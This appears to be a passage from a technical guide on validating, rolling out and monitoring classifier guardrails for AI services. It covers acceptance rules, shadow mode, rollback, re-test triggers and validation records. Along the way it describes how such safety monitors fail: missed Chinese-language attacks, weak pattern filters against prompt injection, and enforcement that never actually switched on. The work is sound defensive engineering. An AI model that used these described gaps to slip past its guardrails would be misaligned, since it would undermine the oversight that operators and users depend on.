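It helps to calculate how often a good guardrail would fail. Suppose there are ten categories of harm and the true TPR is 75% in each. With 200 prompts per category, all ten pass about 98% of the time. With 100 per category, the same limit requires 69 flags, and each category passes 93% of the time, but all ten pass only 48% of the time. The response-time counts are less exact because slow requests tend to come in bursts, so the team should spread those 10,000 requests over several runs.

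The choice of cutoff can change the conclusion. Shire and Kim acknowledge that they set their twofold cutoff for damage after seeing their first scores. With a cutoff of 2.5, five of the nine first-phase cases would have counted as damaged instead of eight.

### A gate that held, and a guard that rejected everything

*BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) applied rules like these to a driving simulation. Its model predicts what will happen in the next 2.5 seconds if a simulated car follows an expert driving program or makes one of 12 other manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left. A selector then picks the option with the best predicted balance of distance from other road users, progress and comfort. In 87 test situations, the selector raised the average score from 0.536 to 0.570, a statistically clear improvement.

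The researchers had also set a rule in advance that the selector must not reduce the average minimum distance to other road users. That distance fell by 0.033 metres, so the selector failed. They couldn't tell whether such a small drop mattered, because they hadn't repeated the expert's drives to see how much the distance varies by chance. They kept the rule anyway because they believed nobody should change it after seeing the result.

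The rule did not allow for random variation, so a selector with no real effect on distance would fail it about half the time. A guardrail team can avoid this by first testing its current version several times and setting a tolerance based on how much the results vary.

Khanzada and colleagues then tried a more cautious guard. They measured how far the model overestimated the distance in 88 validation situations, and set a safety margin of 7.5 metres, which covered the worst overestimate in about 95% of them. The guard's cautious estimate held for 99.62% of the manoeuvres, but the guard rejected all of them, so the car followed the expert in all 88 situations, as it would have without the selector. The high coverage was almost guaranteed, because the researchers measured it on the same situations they had used to set the margin. They did not then let the selector control the simulated car.

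*BranchDrive* also shows why a rule must specify how to treat uncertainty. Before using a replayed drive, the researchers checked that it matched the original up to the moment of the manoeuvre. They required 98% of individual replays and 90% of complete sets of replays to match. Only 94.6% of individual replays matched, which missed the first target, but 87 of 95 complete sets did (91.6%), which met the second. The 95% interval for the complete sets ran from 86.3% to 96.8%, so this result would have failed a rule requiring the lower limit to exceed 90%.

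Acceptance rules need limits on both TPR and FPR, because a guardrail that flags everything has a TPR of 100% and one that flags nothing has an FPR of 0%. The software company Red Hat illustrates the first case with a one-line guardrail that always answers "BLOCK" and gets a perfect score on any test made up only of harmful prompts.

If Pal and colleagues had tested candidate models for Uber's guardrail only on attacks, the wrong one would have scored better. The smallest candidate let through 11% of a general set of attacks, compared with 15% for the model they chose. But it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved 99% to 100%.

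The same report should include speed. On Red Hat's prompt-injection test, a filter based on text patterns blocked 17% of the risky prompts and 3.3% of the safe ones, while a small language model blocked 82% of the risky prompts and 2.3% of the safe ones. The language model's median response time was 45 ms, compared with 14 ms for the filter, and its 95th percentile was 294 ms, compared with 21 ms. The language model was clearly the better classifier, but it would fail the response-time rule in the table above.

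### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the guardrail scores live requests and records its decisions, but the service doesn't act on them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after offline tests and simulations but before a limited release. It recommends full deployment only after the team has tested rollback and monitoring.

Shadow mode can find faults that earlier tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of software upgrades for robots and similar agents, tests in an isolated environment found 60% of the detected faults and shadow mode found the other 40%. Unstable retries appeared only in shadow mode because they depended on live timing. The split may differ for guardrails.

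*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes in detail how a detector was moved from shadow mode to enforcement. The detector looks for AI-written reports that sound plausible but stem from a system error. Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for enforcement. No recurring false alarm could remain unfixed, the detector had to have either a confirmed catch or a period without flags, and days without flags had to require almost no calls to a language model.

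On its first live run, the detector wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as filler text in about ten sources. Wu fixed this the same day, and the detector flagged nothing in the next 26 days. Before turning enforcement on, Wu checked the switch and found that the program never loaded the file containing the setting, so the detector would have stayed in shadow mode. The detector's automated tests had also been adding false failures to its production records for about two months.

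Enforcement still didn't work on the first day. The software added the detector's verdicts to its list of problems only after preparing the input for quality scoring, so, contrary to the reports, the verdicts couldn't affect the scores. A team can catch this kind of fault by sending a known harmful prompt through the live service and checking that the service blocks it.

Once fixed, the detector raised no flags in 12 days of enforcement. Wu therefore followed the rules and reported precision, the share of flags that are correct, as undefined. The absence of flags is weak evidence that the detector works. In offline tests, it had caught all six examples of known faults but none of four new kinds.

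### Limited enforcement, full enforcement and rollback

The next stage enforces decisions for a small share of users, because shadow mode can't show how people react to a block. Users may rephrase a request, appeal or leave, and attackers may look for a way around the guardrail.

Suppose a service handles a million benign requests a day and first releases the new version to 1% of its users. If the FPR has unexpectedly risen to 15%, as in the worst update Shire and Kim measured, the guardrail wrongly blocks about 1,500 requests a day instead of the 150,000 it would block under a full release. The team should assign users, rather than individual requests, to the new version. Otherwise, a blocked user can try again and may reach the old version.

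Pal and colleagues describe how Uber takes a change through these stages. Each AI agent has its own policy, a list of allowed and blocked kinds of request, and nobody edits a policy that is in use. A developer copies it, changes the copy and tests the result on three sets of prompts: clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of live traffic. The test sets can't include the examples that prompted the change. The new version must meet limits the team set beforehand for security, usefulness, reliability and response time. An independent human reviewer must then approve it before it goes through shadow mode and limited enforcement.

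The same saved copy goes through every stage, so the version that goes live is the one the team tested. If a problem appears, the team keeps or restores the previous version. A policy is a configuration file, so the team can replace it without redeploying the software that runs the model. In production, the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block.

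A rollback has to restore both the old backbone and its T. In the earlier example, an update raised and widened the scores, and the team raised T from 2.33 to 3.19. If the team goes back to the old backbone but leaves T at 3.19, the FPR falls to 0.07% and the TPR falls from 75% to 42%. No user would complain, so the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. Rescoring a few stored prompts after a rollback would reveal it immediately.

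The team must also know which version is running. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that reports the saved version of its rules separately from the version it is enforcing. If a server fails to load a new version, it keeps the last one that worked. This avoids an interruption, but without the separate report an administrator might wrongly believe that the change had taken effect on every server.

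### Monitoring when labels are scarce

After release, the team sees every score but learns the correct answer for only a few requests. It can monitor three signals without reviewer labels, but each misses some problems.

The flag rate is the easiest metric to monitor, but it includes both correct flags and false alarms. In the example with two bell curves, the flag rate rises from 1.74% to 2.48% if the harmful share rises from 1% to 2%, or if the FPR rises from 1% to 1.75%. Pal and colleagues therefore use changes in the block rate and disagreements between the active and shadow versions only to choose examples to investigate.

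The score distribution gives an earlier warning, because scores can move towards T before many requests cross it. This requires logging the score of every request, including those the guardrail passes. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* warns against relying on a log of would-be blocks, because that log stays empty if T is just above the highest score, and the guardrail then looks as if it never ran. A change in either the traffic or the system can shift the scores, and rerunning stored prompts shows which one changed.

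Users appeal false alarms but not missed attacks, since nobody appeals when a harmful request succeeds. The number of appeals also depends on how easy it is to appeal, so moving the appeal button to a more prominent place could double it without any change in the false positive rate.

None of these signals measures the TPR, so the team should regularly send labelled harmful prompts through the live service. Reviewers have time to check only some interactions, so the team also needs to choose those carefully. At Uber, a stronger language model judges sampled interactions without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree, because both models can make the same mistake.

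Labels can also help a team decide how extensive a repair should be. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a system that puts a small adjustable layer around a safety classifier. When traffic shifts, the system repairs the layer first and fine-tunes the classifier only if that repair fails within a fixed budget of labels.

### Changes that call for a re-test

The smallest adequate test depends on what a change could affect:

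| Change | Smallest adequate test |
|---|---|
| New driver, compiler or serving software | Raw scores of a few hundred stored prompts, before and after |
| New type of accelerator | The same comparison under realistic load, plus a load test |
| Lower numerical precision | FPR and TPR at T on the full stored sets |
| New chat template, system instruction, tokeniser or length limit | Token comparison, then FPR and TPR at T |
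| Any fine-tuning of the backbone, however short | FPR and TPR at T, AUROC, and FPR on alarming but harmless prompts |
| New backbone | All acceptance rules, followed by every release stage |
| New version of a hosted guard model | Stored prompts through both versions, then shadow mode |
| New main model behind a guardrail that screens answers | FPR and TPR on the new model's answers to stored requests |
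| New list of harms | Relabelled stored prompts, then FPR and TPR |
| New language, feature or group of customers | Fresh labelled requests from that group |
| New gateway version or settings | One harmless and one clearly harmful prompt through every route |
| More traffic, fewer workers or a shorter deadline | Load test |
| No known change for three months | Stored prompts again, plus a fresh sample of live requests |

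If the smallest test shows a shift, the team moves on to the full stored sets. A change that affects several rows requires the tests for all of those rows.

Merging a LoRA adapter into the backbone's weights is a smaller change than training one, and it barely changed AUROC in Duan's benchmark. If the team has already tested the adapter, comparing raw scores before and after the merge should be enough.

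Gateway upgrades can change which requests a guardrail blocks, and they are easy to overlook. API7's gateway can block requests that closely resemble any example on a forbidden list. In versions before 1.0.0, an empty setting could stop such a guardrail from loading, although the dashboard still showed it as active. The upgrade repairs some of these settings, so a guardrail that had screened nothing can suddenly start blocking requests.

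This kind of guardrail also needs a new T whenever the team changes the embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning. API7 tested five embedding models on the same prompts. A threshold of 0.55 blocked no benign prompts with one of OpenAI's models but blocked 55% of them with Google's. Scores also varied with the language of the attack. With English examples, the median attack score on the OpenAI model fell from 0.487 for English attacks to 0.378 for Chinese ones. API7 had chosen a threshold of 0.43 for that model, so the guardrail missed more than half of the Chinese attacks.

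Medical regulation provides a precedent for agreeing on changes and tests in advance. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, its final guidance on these plans for medical devices that use AI. A plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper treats changes to prompts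 and guardrails as ways a device can evolve, and lists shadow deployment as a possible kind of evidence. The discussion paper is not guidance and doesn't commit the FDA to any approach.

### Testing every change or ranking by risk

A company with hundreds of probes may want to test the most vulnerable ones first. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by how much AUROC each is likely to lose. It uses only information available before the update, such as the kind of update, the probe's task and layer, its original AUROC and how well it separated the two classes.

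Duan compared the predictor with lookup tables, which use the average loss in similar past cases. The measure was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Each test withheld one kind of case from training:

| Withheld from training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
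| One monitoring task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One language model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Duan decided beforehand that the predictor would count as a success if it beat the best table by at least 0.05 in two of the four tests. It did so in three, missing the margin only for a new language model, where it had just one other model to learn from. When the team could re-test only 30% of the probes, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUROC drops than the alternatives.

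This predictor is useful for deciding what to test first, but it can't replace the test, and Duan doesn't propose that it should. It also predicts falls in AUROC, which is the wrong measure for a fixed threshold because such falls revealed almost none of the damage in Shire and Kim's study. To rank its guardrails by the risk to their thresholds, a company would have to train a similar predictor on past changes in FPR.

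Most teams have little reason to skip the stored-prompt test, since 6,400 benign prompts at 50 ms each take just over five minutes on one machine. Ranking updates by risk makes more sense for work that needs people or a full copy of the service, such as labelling live requests and running load tests. Duan recommends spot checks even for quantisation, the safest kind of update in the benchmark.

With frequent testing, some good versions will fail by chance. Under the FPR rule above, an on-target guardrail fails about 3% of the time, or once or twice a year with weekly releases. The team can set a rule in advance that allows one repeat on a fresh, larger sample. Repeating the test until it passes would defeat its purpose.

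Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the FPR by a tenth of its current value, the final FPR is 2.6 times the original, even though no single step looks alarming. Each version therefore has to meet the fixed limit and also compare well with the previous version.

### The validation record

A later team can compare its results with earlier ones only if it knows exactly what the earlier team tested. A record for the running example might contain:

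| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Backbone | Name and exact revision, with its configuration file |
| Precision | bfloat16 weights, 32-bit score |
| Hardware and software | Accelerator type, and versions of the driver and serving software |
| Input format | Hashes of the chat template and tokeniser, and the length limit |
| Guardrail | Hash of the probe file, and the layer it reads |
| Threshold | T = 2.326, flags scores at or above T, target FPR 1% |
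| Benign reference set | Hash, source, date and number of prompts |
| FPR | 64 flags in 6,400, or 1.00% (95% interval 0.77% to 1.28%) |
| TPR | Flags, prompts and interval for each category of harm |
| Service | Response times, missing verdicts, deadline and failure policy |
| Decision | Acceptance rules with their date, result, reviewer and release stage |
| Rollback | Previous backbone, guardrail and T, as one set |

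A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. Khanzada and colleagues release their data with SHA-256 hashes, a common type. For a reference set, a matching hash shows that nobody has added or removed prompts since the last test. The team still needs the prompts themselves to score them again.

Records are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Shire and Kim fixed the exact revision of every model, but their first-phase records omit software package versions. For four of their 18 main cases, including the one with the largest rise in FPR, they also lack some records of which type of chip processed the prompts, so they relied on a note in another record to conclude that the chip was the same before and after the update. Their hardware test, on a single model, suggests that the missing chip records matter little.

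It is safest for the release software to write the record itself. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* saves each policy change and its log entry in a single database operation, so neither is saved without the other. The gateway only adds to the log, so a correction appears as a new entry and the original remains.
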